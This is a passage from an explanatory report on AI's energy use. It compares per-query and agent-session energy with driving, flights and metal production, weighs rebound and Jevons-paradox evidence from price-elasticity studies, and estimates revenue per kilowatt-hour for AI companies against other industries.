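The forecast's weak point is the 4.2. It has held since 2018, but EPRI and Epoch AI expect it to slow, almost certainly by the 2030s, because costs rise with it. The three factors also affect one another. For example, if chips improve faster than expected, companies may do more calculations and save no power.

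### Kilometres, flights and tonnes of metal

The typical American car in Hausfather's post travels 22.2 miles on a gallon of petrol, or 35.7 km. A US gallon holds about 33.7 kWh of energy, so:

33.7 kWh ÷ 35.7 km = 0.94 kWh, or 940 Wh, per kilometre

940 Wh ÷ 0.24 Wh = about 3,900 simple queries

940 Wh ÷ 41 Wh = 23 of Couch's agent sessions

940 Wh ÷ 600 Wh = 1.6 of Hausfather's agent sessions

Someone who sends 20 simple queries a day would take more than six months to use as much energy as driving one kilometre. Hausfather's average day with an agent, at 3 kWh, uses about as much as driving three kilometres.

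A long-haul aircraft burns about 3 litres of fuel per passenger for every 100 km, so by the same method, a return trip from London to New York uses roughly 3,200 kWh per passenger. The figures for steel and aluminium are those used in the world totals given earlier.

| Item | Energy | Simple queries (0.24 Wh) | Agent sessions (600 Wh to 41 Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kilometre in a petrol car | 0.94 kWh | 3,900 | 1.6 to 23 |
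| London–New York return, one passenger | 3,200 kWh | 13 million | 5,300 to 78,000 |
| One tonne of steel | 5,400 kWh | 23 million | 9,000 to 130,000 |
| One tonne of aluminium, smelting only | 14,000 kWh | 58 million | 23,000 to 340,000 |

On the same basis, training Grok 4 used about as much energy as 97,000 of those return flights, or as making 57,000 tonnes of steel, about 15 minutes of world output.

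These comparisons use final energy. If they instead counted the fuel burned at a power plant that turned 40% of it into electricity for the data centre, one kilometre of driving would equal about 1,600 queries instead of 3,900. The choice of car matters even more. An electric car that uses 0.3 kWh per mile needs only 0.19 kWh per kilometre, or about 780 queries, and the energy used in one of Hausfather's sessions would move it more than three kilometres.

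The equivalent driving distance also depends on whether the comparison uses carbon dioxide emissions or energy. Vartziotis and colleagues equate the emissions from their engineer's ten weeks of agent use with those from driving 390 km, but the 250 kWh it used would power a petrol car for only about 260 km. The distances differ because they assume that American electricity emits 384 grams per kilowatt-hour over its whole life cycle, while burning petrol releases only about 260 grams.

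Small amounts of energy per task can still add up. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each sent 20 short queries and gave an agent ten tasks every day, the average demand would be 63 GW, almost all of it from the agents. That is about as much as all data centres were expected to draw in 2026. The calculation is not a forecast, and it relies on Hausfather's figure of 150 Wh per agent task.

### Does working from home save energy?

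A digital task saves energy only if it replaces something physical. Having an agent write code, for example, does not reduce anyone's driving. Telework is the most studied case, and there the replacement looks direct because a person who works at home does not commute that day.

Hook, Court and colleagues (2020) screened more than 9,000 articles for *A systematic review of the energy and climate impacts of teleworking* and found 39 studies with usable evidence. In 26 of them telework reduced energy use, and in eight it made no difference or increased it. Most of the saving came from shorter commuting distances, and some from lower energy use in offices. But the more rigorous studies, which also counted home energy and trips unrelated to work, generally found smaller savings. The count of 26 to eight is too favourable to telework because it gives studies that looked only at commuting the same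 weight as the broader ones.

Extra heating at home is one of the effects that offset the energy saved by not commuting. Crow and Millot (2020), writing for the IEA, estimated that a day of working at home raises a household's energy use by between 7% and 23%, depending on the region and season. Working at home usually cut emissions for people who drove more than about six kilometres to work, but could raise them for people who drove less or took public transport. A 12-kilometre round trip takes 11 kWh in the American car above, and a day's extra heating in a cold house can exceed that. Crow and Millot calculated that if everyone in the world who could work from home did so one day a week, it would save about 1% of the oil that passenger road transport uses.

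People who telework may also change where they live and what they do with the time they save. Someone who commutes 20 km a day, five days a week, covers 100 km. If they move further out and commute 40 km a day on three days, the total rises to 120 km. Caldarola and Sorrell (2022), in *Do teleworkers travel less?*, found that most teleworkers in England's National Travel Survey for 2005 to 2019 travelled further each week than non-teleworkers, because they had longer commutes and made more trips for other purposes. This kind of survey can't fully separate cause from effect, since people who already live far from work have the most reason to work from home.

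The emissions saved by teleworking depend heavily on how often people do it. In *Climate mitigation potentials of teleworking are sensitive to changes in lifestyle and workplace rather than ICT usage*, Tao, Yang and colleagues (2023) modelled American workers, partly with data on Microsoft's employees. Working entirely from home cut work-related emissions by up to 54%, two to four days a week cut them by 11% to 29%, and one day cut them by only 2%. One day saves so little because an office uses nearly as much energy with a fifth of its staff missing, and people make other trips on their days at home. The energy used by computers and video calls hardly affected the result.

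### Video meetings and online shopping

A video call uses very little energy compared with the journey it might replace. In *Comparison of the energy, carbon and time costs of videoconferencing and in-person meetings*, Ong, Moors and Sivaraman (2014) counted the equipment and the network as well as the travel, and estimated that a video meeting uses at most 7% of the energy of meeting in person. In *Trend towards virtual and hybrid conferences may be an effective climate change mitigation strategy*, Tao, Steckel and colleagues (2021) found that moving conferences online cut energy use by 90%.

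Both comparisons assume that the people on the call would otherwise have travelled, but many would not have. Online conferences draw people who could never have afforded the flight, and most calls between colleagues replace a phone call or nothing at all. Even so, at 7% of the energy, video meetings save energy overall as long as more than seven in every hundred replace a journey like those in the study.

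Video meetings became routine between 2019 and 2024, but any flights they replaced were too few to stop air travel from growing. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported that passenger traffic in 2024 was 3.8% above its 2019 level. Video may still have replaced some flights. Traffic had been growing by several percent a year before the pandemic, so it might have been higher without video, and most passengers travel for reasons that a call can't serve.

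Online shopping replaces a shopper's car trip with a van delivery, and which emits less per item depends on how many items each vehicle carries. Edwards, McKinnon and Cullinane (2010), in *Comparative analysis of the carbon footprints of conventional and online retailing*, calculated that delivering a small item to a British home produced only 181 grams of carbon dioxide, because a van makes many stops on one round. An average shopping trip by car produced 4,274 grams, so a driver would have to buy 24 items on one trip to match the van's emissions per item. Failed deliveries and returned goods narrow the gap, and it disappears if the shopper walks or was going past the shop anyway.

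Later work found that the type of retailer can reverse the result. Shahmohammadi, Steinmann and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative greenhouse gas footprinting of online versus traditional shopping for fast-moving consumer goods*, simulated many British purchases of everyday household products. Delivery from a supermarket's own shops had lower emissions per item than a visit to the shop in 63% of cases. Parcels from online-only sellers had higher emissions per item than a visit to the shop in 81% of cases, largely because customers ordered only a few items at a time.

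These shopping studies measure emissions per item bought, so they can't show whether people buy more when ordering is easy or use the time saved to drive somewhere else. In their review *Digitalisation of goods*, Court and Sorrell (2020) found the same gap in research on digital books, music and films. Many of the studies assumed that each digital copy replaced a physical one and left out any increase in how much people read, listened or watched.

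### Savings from AI in transport and industry

AI can also reduce the energy needed to make a journey or a tonne of steel, without replacing either. The IEA estimates that scaling up existing AI applications could save 13.5 EJ a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy and nearly eight times what data centres used in 2025. About 8 EJ of the savings would come from industry, and much of the rest from cars and trucks. At a Brazilian steelworks, for example, software forecasts the temperature inside a blast furnace so that operators can use less fuel per tonne of iron.

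The 13.5 EJ estimate is a potential, not a prediction, because it assumes that companies and governments remove the barriers to using these tools. The IEA reports that most successes so far are individual cases. Energy companies name a lack of digital skills as their biggest obstacle. Much of the equipment is also not connected. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, and little more than a quarter of cars have a data connection. In many countries, regulated utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have little reason to choose software over new wires.

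The systems that tune furnaces and heating are mostly small, specialised models. The IEA says they typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the large general models behind the growth in data centres. A steelworks could get most of the saving without the large models, so it would be a mistake to subtract that saving from the energy used by chatbots and coding agents.

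## Why has computing's energy use risen while each calculation needs less?

The total energy that computing uses equals the energy for one unit of service multiplied by the number of units:

E = e × Q

Computing's energy use is e × Q, where e is the energy per unit of service and Q is the number of units, such as queries or calculations. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use at AI data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If both figures apply to the same work, Q must have risen at least fifteenfold in a year, since 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. Some of that growth happened because AI became cheaper, and the rest came from new users and from models that could do new things. Whether efficiency saves energy depends on how much of the growth came from cheaper AI.

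### When a saving turns into extra use

Greater efficiency makes a service cheaper, so people buy more of it, which offsets part of the energy saved. Economists call this the rebound effect. In the extreme case, called the Jevons paradox, total energy use rises. William Stanley Jevons, an English economist, observed in the 1860s that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

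Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If ε is the same at every price, Q is proportional to the price raised to the power −ε. Suppose that the whole price falls in step with e. Then:

Q ∝ e^(−ε)

E = e × Q ∝ e^(1 − ε)

If ε is below 1, the exponent is positive and total energy falls along with e. Above 1, the exponent is negative and total energy rises. Halving e gives these results:

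| Price elasticity | Amount of service | Total energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times the old level | 0.62 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times |

Energy is usually only a share s of the price, though. A 1% fall in e, the energy per calculation, then lowers the price by s%, and people buy sε% more calculations, where ε is the size of the price elasticity of demand. For small changes, total energy use varies as e^(1 − sε), so it rises as e falls, a Jevons paradox, only if ε is greater than 1/s.

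For AI, electricity's share of the price, s, is small. A common AI chip rated at 700 watts needs about 1.7 kilowatts once the rest of the server and the building are included, using Epoch AI's ratios. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 14 cents an hour. Such chips rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025, so electricity was about 6% of the price. Halving the electricity and changing nothing else would lower the price by 3%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, customers would buy less than 5% more computing, and total energy use would fall to 52% of its old level. Demand would need an elasticity of about 17 to cancel the saving.

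So saving electricity does little by itself to make AI cheaper. Chips and software that get more calculations out of the same hardware have a bigger effect, because they cut both hardware and electricity costs per calculation. Their effect is close to the first rule, in which the whole price falls with e.

*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) applies the same reasoning to cryptocurrency. Mining normally uses electricity on calculations that have no other use, and some researchers propose replacing them with useful ones, such as the matrix multiplication that AI depends on. The mining reward would then subsidise useful computing and lower its price. In one example, mining uses a quarter as much electricity as useful computing, and the elasticity is 3. Replacing the wasteful calculations raises total electricity use by 20%, because people buy so much more useful computing.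 The elasticity needed for an increase also depends on energy's share of the cost. If electricity makes up 80% of the cost of mining but only 40% of the cost of useful computing, that elasticity rises from just over 1 to just over 2, assuming a small mining reward.

### Demand that grows for other reasons

The rebound formula assumes that people's wish for the service stays the same and only its price changes. A fuller version adds a term, A, for everything else that affects demand:

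Q = A × p^(−ε)

A, the demand for computing at a given price, rises when more people hear about AI, or when a model can do a job that no earlier model could do at any price. Suppose that e, the energy per calculation, and the price both halve, and that the price elasticity of demand is 0.5. Total energy use falls to 0.71 of its old level if A stays the same. If A rises by more than 41%, total energy use goes up, even though the response to price is too weak to cause a Jevons paradox.

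Agents are the clearest example of such growth. The IEA estimates that a medium-sized model uses about 0.05 Wh of GPU electricity to write a plain reply, but 50 Wh to carry out a multi-step task with reasoning turned on. A user who switches from one to the other needs a thousand times as much energy per request, which cancels out three years of tenfold annual efficiency gains. Agents can also run without anyone waiting for them, so people's time no longer limits how much computing they use.

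The two causes can't be completely separated, because efficiency helped make the new abilities possible. AI chips now do 10 to 20 times as many calculations per joule as they did in 2016. A training run that draws 150 megawatts today would have needed 1.5 to 3 gigawatts with the older chips, and it's hard to imagine anyone paying for that. Part of the growth in A is therefore a delayed result of cheaper computing, which a study of week-to-week prices would miss.

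### How each calculation came to need less

The number of calculations that leading AI chips perform per joule has grown by 30% to 40% a year over the past decade, according to the IEA. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch. Chip designers have also added circuits designed mainly to multiply matrices, and moved memory closer to the processor so that data travels less far. The gains are slowing as transistors become harder to shrink.

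Software has improved faster than chips. The IEA cites research by Ho and colleagues (2024) which found that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. With chips improving by 35% a year, the energy needed to train a model of fixed ability falls to about a quarter each year:

1 ÷ (2.8 × 1.35) = 0.26

Several techniques besides caching have reduced the energy needed to run a trained model. Batching lets a chip read the model's parameters from memory once and use them to answer many users' requests. Quantisation stores the parameters as shorter, less precise numbers, which take less energy to move and multiply. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few words and the large model checks them all at once.

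Google reported that these and other changes cut the energy used by its median text prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025. This is one company's figure, and Google's way of calculating the median may overstate the improvement, because moving ordinary questions to a smaller model would count as a gain in efficiency even if no model had improved. That would still save energy for many users, but it doesn't mean that every task now takes a thirty-third of the energy.

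Better cooling can save less energy than it once could. Lowering a building's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its total electricity use by a quarter, but a site already at 1.13 could save at most another 12%. Companies also largely fix a site's PUE when they choose its location and cooling system, and older buildings will take years to close.

There may be more to gain from idle machines. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that servers answering users' requests will be only 20% utilised in 2030, because companies need enough of them for the busiest hours. They assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. If a busy one drew all of its rated power, the average would be:

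0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 20% = 36% of rated power

Almost half of that electricity would go to idle servers. The assumptions are uncertain because nobody has published good measurements from commercial sites. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle power could reach 50% of rated power, because operators keep servers out of sleep mode so they respond faster.

### The flat 2010s

For most of the 2010s, efficiency almost kept up with demand. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, estimated that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%. Koomey, one of the co-authors, gives the details in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020):

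| Worldwide | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances | 6.5 times as many |
| Data traffic | 11 times as much |
| Storage capacity | 26 times as much |
| Physical servers | 30% more |
| Servers needed per workload | one-fifth |
| Energy intensity of servers | one-quarter |
| Storage energy per terabyte | almost one-tenth |
| PUE | 25% lower |

A compute instance is a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. A company that gave each program its own server had many machines that did little but still drew power. Virtual machines let it run several programs on one server and switch the others off, which is how so much more computing fitted on so few extra servers. Energy per instance fell by about 20% a year, to 0.163 of its 2010 level. There were 6.5 times as many instances, so total energy use rose by 6% (6.5 × 0.163 = 1.06).

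According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, American data centres roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005. Growth was minimal from about 2010, and the total stayed near 60 TWh from 2014 to 2016. In those years, many companies closed their own server rooms and moved to large shared data centres, which had better cooling and kept their machines busier.

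It is less certain how flat the world total was. *How much energy do data centers use?* reports two estimates for 2020, 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Hintemann. The American figures don't resolve this difference, because some of the same people worked on both the American and the world estimates. Even a total of 400 TWh would be consistent with a large fall in energy per unit of service, given how much the service grew.

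### Why the flat period ended

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that American data centres used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. From 2017 the number of servers rose, and servers with GPUs for AI became common enough to affect total electricity use. Electricity use in 2018 was already above every scenario in the laboratory's previous report, from 2016, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data centers consumed 4.4% of US power in 2023*.

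Growth in the number of servers without AI chips also raised electricity use. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres had 16.3 million servers in 2018 and 30.9 million in 2024, of which only 4.2 million had AI chips. The number of other servers grew by around two-thirds, after a decade in which virtual machines had limited such growth. Data centres' electricity use rose about 2.5-fold over those six years while the number of servers rose 1.9-fold, so the average server used about a third more electricity.

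Companies could also make some of the savings of the 2010s only once, such as those from moving programs from five idle servers to one busy one. Masanet's group calculated in 2020 that the remaining potential savings could absorb one more doubling of demand. The average American PUE improved from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, but that saved only 6% of the electricity for a given amount of computing equipment. Chips kept improving too, but Smith and colleagues conclude that the growth in computing more than offset the gains.

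### How low the energy of a calculation could go

The best-known physical limit comes from Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. The minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The 700-watt chip above does at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so each one takes at least 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. The true gap is smaller, because multiplying two numbers on an ordinary chip erases many bits, but it is still huge. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives 0.0001 to 0.002 Wh for each token that a language model writes. Even the lowest figure, 0.36 joules, would be enough to erase about 10²⁰ bits at the limit.

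CMOS chips, the type used today, will stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit, because they have to charge and discharge their wires, and their transistors leak current and need enough voltage to switch reliably. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds up these losses and estimates that CMOS chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the processors of the time. If efficiency improved by 30% to 40% a year, that would take 16 to 20 years. The 200-fold figure is a central estimate with a wide range, and it assumes very low-precision numbers, which don't suit every task.

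Moving data between chips and memory takes a growing share of the energy, so some of the next efficiency gains may come from reducing it. The IEA mentions stacking memory on top of processors, which makes the chips harder to cool, and replacing electrical links with optical ones. In principle, a reversible computer, which never erases information, could use less energy than Landauer's limit, but nobody sells one for this kind of work.

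These limits apply to each calculation, but people pay for answers, which a better algorithm can find with fewer calculations. An algorithm that needs a hundredth as many uses roughly a hundredth of the energy on the same chip. Nobody knows the minimum number of calculations that a useful answer requires.

### Why transport is different

A car has to push air aside and flex its tyres, and no software can remove that work. The force needed to keep it moving on a level road is:

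½ × air density × drag area × speed² + rolling coefficient × mass × gravity

A 1,500-kilogram car with a drag area of 0.65 square metres and a rolling resistance coefficient of 0.01 faces about 300 newtons of drag and 150 newtons of rolling resistance at 100 km an hour. Overcoming that combined force over a kilometre takes about 450 kilojoules, or 0.125 kWh. Speeding up takes further energy in proportion to the car's mass, and a petrol car loses all of that energy as heat in the brakes.

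The typical American petrol car uses 0.94 kWh per kilometre. An electric car uses 0.19 kWh, because its motor wastes much less energy. That is only about one and a half times the energy needed to overcome drag and rolling resistance in this example, so further large savings would need smaller, lighter or slower cars, or more people in each one. Switching from petrol to electric gives a fivefold gain in efficiency that can happen only once, while AI chips make a gain of that size every five or six years.

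Drivers also respond weakly to cheaper travel. Small and Van Dender (2007), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, studied American states from 1966 to 2001. They estimated that a 10% fall in the fuel cost of driving a kilometre led people to drive about 2% further in the long run, and only about 1% further by the end of the period, when incomes were higher. With an elasticity of 0.22, halving the fuel used per kilometre would cut total fuel to 0.58 of its old level. (The elasticity is for the fuel cost alone, so there is no need to multiply it by s.)

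One likely reason is that driving takes time, and most people whose fuel bill halves don't want to spend twice as long in the car. For flying, fuel's share of the price matters more. Fuel is perhaps 30% of an airline's costs, so even if the elasticity of demand for tickets were 1, total fuel use would vary as e^0.7 and more efficient aircraft would save a good deal of fuel. Transport's energy use can still rise in a country where more people are buying their first car, but that rise comes from growth in A rather than from efficiency.

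### How strongly AI users respond to price

The most careful estimates use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers pay by the token to use models from many companies. Several companies often host the same freely available model at different prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares how many tokens each host sold per day at the price it charged.

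The first estimate of the elasticity, 0.55, doesn't adjust for model quality, and it is too low because better models tend to cost more and still attract more users. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Adding controls for lasting differences between hosts and for each model's daily fluctuations raised it to 1.11.

The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller than this figure of just above 1, because much of the response comes from customers who switch from one host to another, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's own software also steers requests towards cheap hosts. A market-wide elasticity just above 1 would suggest a mild Jevons paradox, but Demirer and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against one in the short run. They don't rule one out in the long run, since companies may take years to work out how to use a cheaper technology.

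*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used a longer run of data from the same marketplace and estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for the median version of a model. This figure also includes switching between models, but it will be too low if expensive models have advantages that the data don't capture. Zhang and colleagues note that the estimate doesn't fit with how a profit-seeking company sets prices. With an elasticity below 1, a company could raise its price, earn more revenue and serve fewer tokens.

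Other evidence is mixed but mostly on the low side. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall, although people used some very cheap models for so many extra tasks that total tokens went up. Hull and Sattath list three studies of rented cloud computers, a related market:

| Market | Elasticity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts of the same AI model (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.08 to 1.11 | Includes switching between hosts |
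| Versions of AI models (Zhang and colleagues) | about 0.7 | Includes switching; may miss differences in quality |
| Cloud computers, 2013 (Hull and Sattath) | 1.2 | Early market, before modern AI |
| Cloud computers, recent studies (Hull and Sattath) | about 0.5, and 0.63 to 0.94 | General computing, not AI in particular |

### Is this a Jevons paradox?

Elasticities of this size can explain only a small part of AI's growth. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, which is about 35-fold growth per year. Over roughly the same period, the price of a given level of quality fell by 71% a year. With an elasticity of 1.11, the highest of the AI estimates, that fall would have raised use about fourfold a year:

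0.29^(−1.11) = 3.95

The other ninefold increase probably came mainly from more capable models and new uses, above all coding agents. OpenRouter also attracted new customers, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because its token volume grew no faster than the total Google reports for all its products.

Buyers have also used much of the saving to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025. If energy use follows price even loosely, energy per token has fallen much more slowly for the models in use than for models of a fixed quality.

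People who argue that AI shows a Jevons paradox often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a leading model in January 2025 at about a tenth of the usual price. The OpenRouter data give little support to the claim in *Photons = Tokens* that demand exploded as a result. Demirer and colleagues looked at total use around the releases of major models and found an unusual jump above the existing trend for only one, a coding model from xAI. The trend was already steep, so a moderate effect would be hard to see.

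The evidence is therefore against a Jevons paradox in the narrow sense, in which a fall in price leads existing users to buy so much more computing that energy use rises within weeks or months. A long-run version is plausible. If calculations still cost what they did in 2010, there would probably be no AI industry of any size, and data centres might well use less electricity than they do now. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be hard to measure because we can't observe what would have happened if chips had stopped improving. Any such effect would have come from the fall in the overall cost of computing, since electricity is too small a part of that cost for energy savings alone to have caused it.

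Elasticity matters less where companies can't get as much power as they want. An operator with a fixed 100-megawatt connection and a long list of customers will install more efficient chips and do more computing, while still drawing close to 100 megawatts. Total energy use then depends on how many chips and grid connections companies can get.

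## How much economic value does each sector get from a unit of energy?

OpenAI earns about $1.20 in revenue for each kilowatt-hour its computers could draw, while an aluminium smelter earns about $0.21. This gap helps explain how AI companies can outbid factories for power. But revenue is a crude measure of what energy is worth. Ordinary service businesses, such as law firms and shops, produce more value added per kilowatt-hour than OpenAI does.

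### What AI companies earn

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, published the company's computing capacity and annualised revenue for three years. The last column assumes that the computers ran at full power all year:

| Year | Capacity | Annualised revenue | Revenue per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $1.14 |
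| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $1.14 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | $20 billion | $1.20 |

The calculation for 2025 is:

1.9 GW × 8,760 hours = 16.6 TWh

$20 billion ÷ 16.6 billion kWh = $1.20 per kWh

Friar argues that OpenAI's ability to serve customers depends on its computing, and that more computing would have brought in money faster. The steady ratio is consistent with that claim, but it would also appear if OpenAI had bought computing in proportion to its sales.

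Annualised revenue projects the current rate of sales over a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than the year's actual sales. OpenAI's actual revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion, according to news reports. If its capacity grew steadily from 0.6 to 1.9 GW during the year, it averaged 1.25 GW, which gives revenue of $1.19 per kWh. Using full-year figures instead of the latest ones therefore makes little difference, because sales and capacity grew together.

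Two other unknowns matter more, but they change the estimate in opposite directions. If the machines drew 70% of their maximum power on average, OpenAI earned $1.71 for each kilowatt-hour it used. But the 1.9 GW may leave out cooling and other overhead. In *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, Parekh (2026) describes a planned site in Louisiana that will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of computing. With the same overhead, OpenAI's sites would need almost 2.6 GW, and revenue at full use would drop to $0.89 per kWh. Making both adjustments gives $1.27 per kWh.

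If a power plant is 40% efficient, $1.20 of economic value per kWh of electricity equals $0.48 per kWh of fuel, which is the fairer figure to compare with a lorry or an aircraft.

OpenAI also uses part of its capacity to train models and run experiments, which earn nothing directly. Parekh reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected to spend more than twice as much on training as on inference in 2026. If OpenAI divided its electricity the same way, each kilowatt-hour used to answer customers would bring in about $3.60. But OpenAI would have no models to sell without training, so $1.20 is the better estimate for the business as a whole.

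Anthropic's filings for its sale of shares give newer revenue figures. Its revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1,382 million a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Outsiders have to estimate the capacity. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts it at 2 GW at the start of 2026, and a newsletter that Parekh cites projects 5 GW for the year. The quarter had 2,208 hours:

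At 2 GW: $16.96 billion ÷ 4.4 billion kWh = $3.84 per kWh

At 5 GW: $16.96 billion ÷ 11.0 billion kWh = $1.54 per kWh

The same newsletter puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW for 2025, which implies revenue of only about $0.45 per kWh in the third quarter of that year. Anthropic's revenue per kWh therefore at least tripled in a year, unless its capacity in mid-2025 was well below 1.4 GW. Given this change, OpenAI's steady $1.14 to $1.20 per kWh is not representative of the industry in general.

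Rental prices provide a check that doesn't depend on any AI company's accounts. A 700-watt chip that rents for $2 to $3 an hour needs about 1.7 kilowatts at the building's meter, so its owner takes in $1.18 to $1.76 per kWh. Nvidia's newer GB300 chips rent for around $6 an hour, according to *What is a Megawatt Worth?*, a post by Doubleword, which sells AI inference. Each chip is rated at about 1.4 kilowatts, or 3.4 with its share of the server and building, which again gives $1.76 per kWh. *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes an estimate that computing costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, which comes to $1.14 to $1.71 per kWh if it is a yearly cost. Computing capacity therefore sells for about $1.10 to $1.80 per kWh, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about enough to cover that price.

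### Metals, lorries, aircraft and bitcoin

Aluminium sold for roughly $3,000 a tonne on the world market at the start of 2026. Producing a tonne takes 14,000 kWh, so its sale value was about $0.21 per kWh, and each $100 increase in the price per tonne adds less than a cent. American buyers were paying much more because of tariffs. S&P Global (2026) reported a premium of 96.8 cents a pound in January, or about $2,130 a tonne, which would raise the value to $0.37 per kWh.

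| Activity | Assumptions | Revenue per kWh of final energy |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | electricity at $0.05, 60% of costs | $0.08 |
| Steel from iron ore | $600 a tonne, 5,400 kWh | $0.11 |
| Aluminium smelting | $3,000 a tonne, 14,000 kWh | $0.21 |
| Airlines | $1 trillion a year, 3,900 TWh | $0.26 |
| American long-haul lorries | $2.30 a mile, 6.5 miles a gallon | $0.37 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | full use | $1.20 |
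| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | full use, 2 to 5 GW | $1.54 to $3.84 |

The prices for steel, flights and freight are round numbers and vary a good deal from year to year. The table also leaves out private cars, the largest use of energy in transport, because nobody sells the journeys. An American who pays $3 for a gallon of petrol spends about $0.09 per kWh, so the trip must be worth at least that much to the driver and may be worth far more.

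Bitcoin mining is at the bottom for a structural reason. Anyone with cheap power can buy the machines, and the network pays out a fixed number of coins however many people are mining. New miners join until the reward only just covers their costs. Qin, Klaaßen and colleagues (2020), in *Bitcoin's future carbon footprint*, use this to work out revenue from costs. Miners told them that they paid about $0.05 per kWh in 2019, and electricity was about 60% of total cost:

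$0.05 ÷ 0.6 = $0.083 per kWh

Bitcoin's price has risen many times over since then, but miners' revenue per kWh has hardly changed, because a higher coin price attracts more machines, whose energy use offsets the gain. Miners earned roughly 164,000 new coins in 2025 at an average price of about $100,000. If they used 175 TWh, their revenue was a little over $0.09 per kWh. Qin and colleagues also cite older estimates of the energy needed to mine a dollar's worth of metal: 5 megajoules for gold ($0.72 per kWh), 7 for platinum ($0.51) and 9 for rare earths ($0.40).

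Steel's revenue per kWh depends heavily on whether it is divided by total energy or only by electricity. A mill that melts scrap in an electric furnace uses about 600 kWh of electricity per tonne of steel. At $600 a tonne, its revenue is $1.00 per kWh of electricity, nearly as much as OpenAI's. But it can't afford power prices close to OpenAI's, because it has to spend most of the $600 on scrap.

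### Sales are not value added

The scrap mill's problem is a general one, and value added avoids it by leaving out what a firm pays its suppliers. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Its value added was therefore at most $6 billion, or 52% of revenue. In 2025 as a whole the company's computing bill was 160% of its revenue, as Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports, so on this simple definition its value added was negative. (National statisticians might treat some of the training as investment, which would raise it.)

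The $5.6 billion is revenue for cloud companies, which pay much of it to chip makers, and part of it is value added at each stage. Anthropic's full revenue roughly measures the value added of the whole chain, but the matching energy figure has to include the energy used to make the chips and buildings as well as the electricity that runs them.

Manufacturing probably adds little to the energy AI uses. Nvidia estimates that making a board with eight of its H100 chips emits about 1,300 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 164 kilograms per chip. If electricity emits half a kilogram per kWh, that is equivalent to about 330 kWh. Over four years at 70% of full power, the same chip and its share of the data center will use more than 40,000 kWh. Even if making the chip and the rest of its server took ten times as much energy as this estimate, manufacturing would add only 8%.

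Making the building's materials also adds little to the energy total. Suppose a 100-megawatt site contains 20,000 tonnes of steel and 13,000 tonnes of cement. Making them takes about 120 GWh, roughly 1% of what the site would use in 20 years at 70% load. These quantities are invented, but the real ones would have to be far higher to change the conclusion. Energy used outside the main process matters more for aluminium. Turning bauxite ore into the oxide that smelters use, and making the carbon blocks that carry the current, takes at least another 6,000 kWh per tonne of metal. Including this energy lowers aluminium's revenue per kWh from $0.21 to $0.15.

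National accounts give value added directly, and for the United States it is possible to set them beside the government's energy statistics. All the figures here are rounded:

| United States | Value added | Final energy | Value added per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services, without transport and housing (2023) | $19 trillion | 2,750 TWh | $6.90 |
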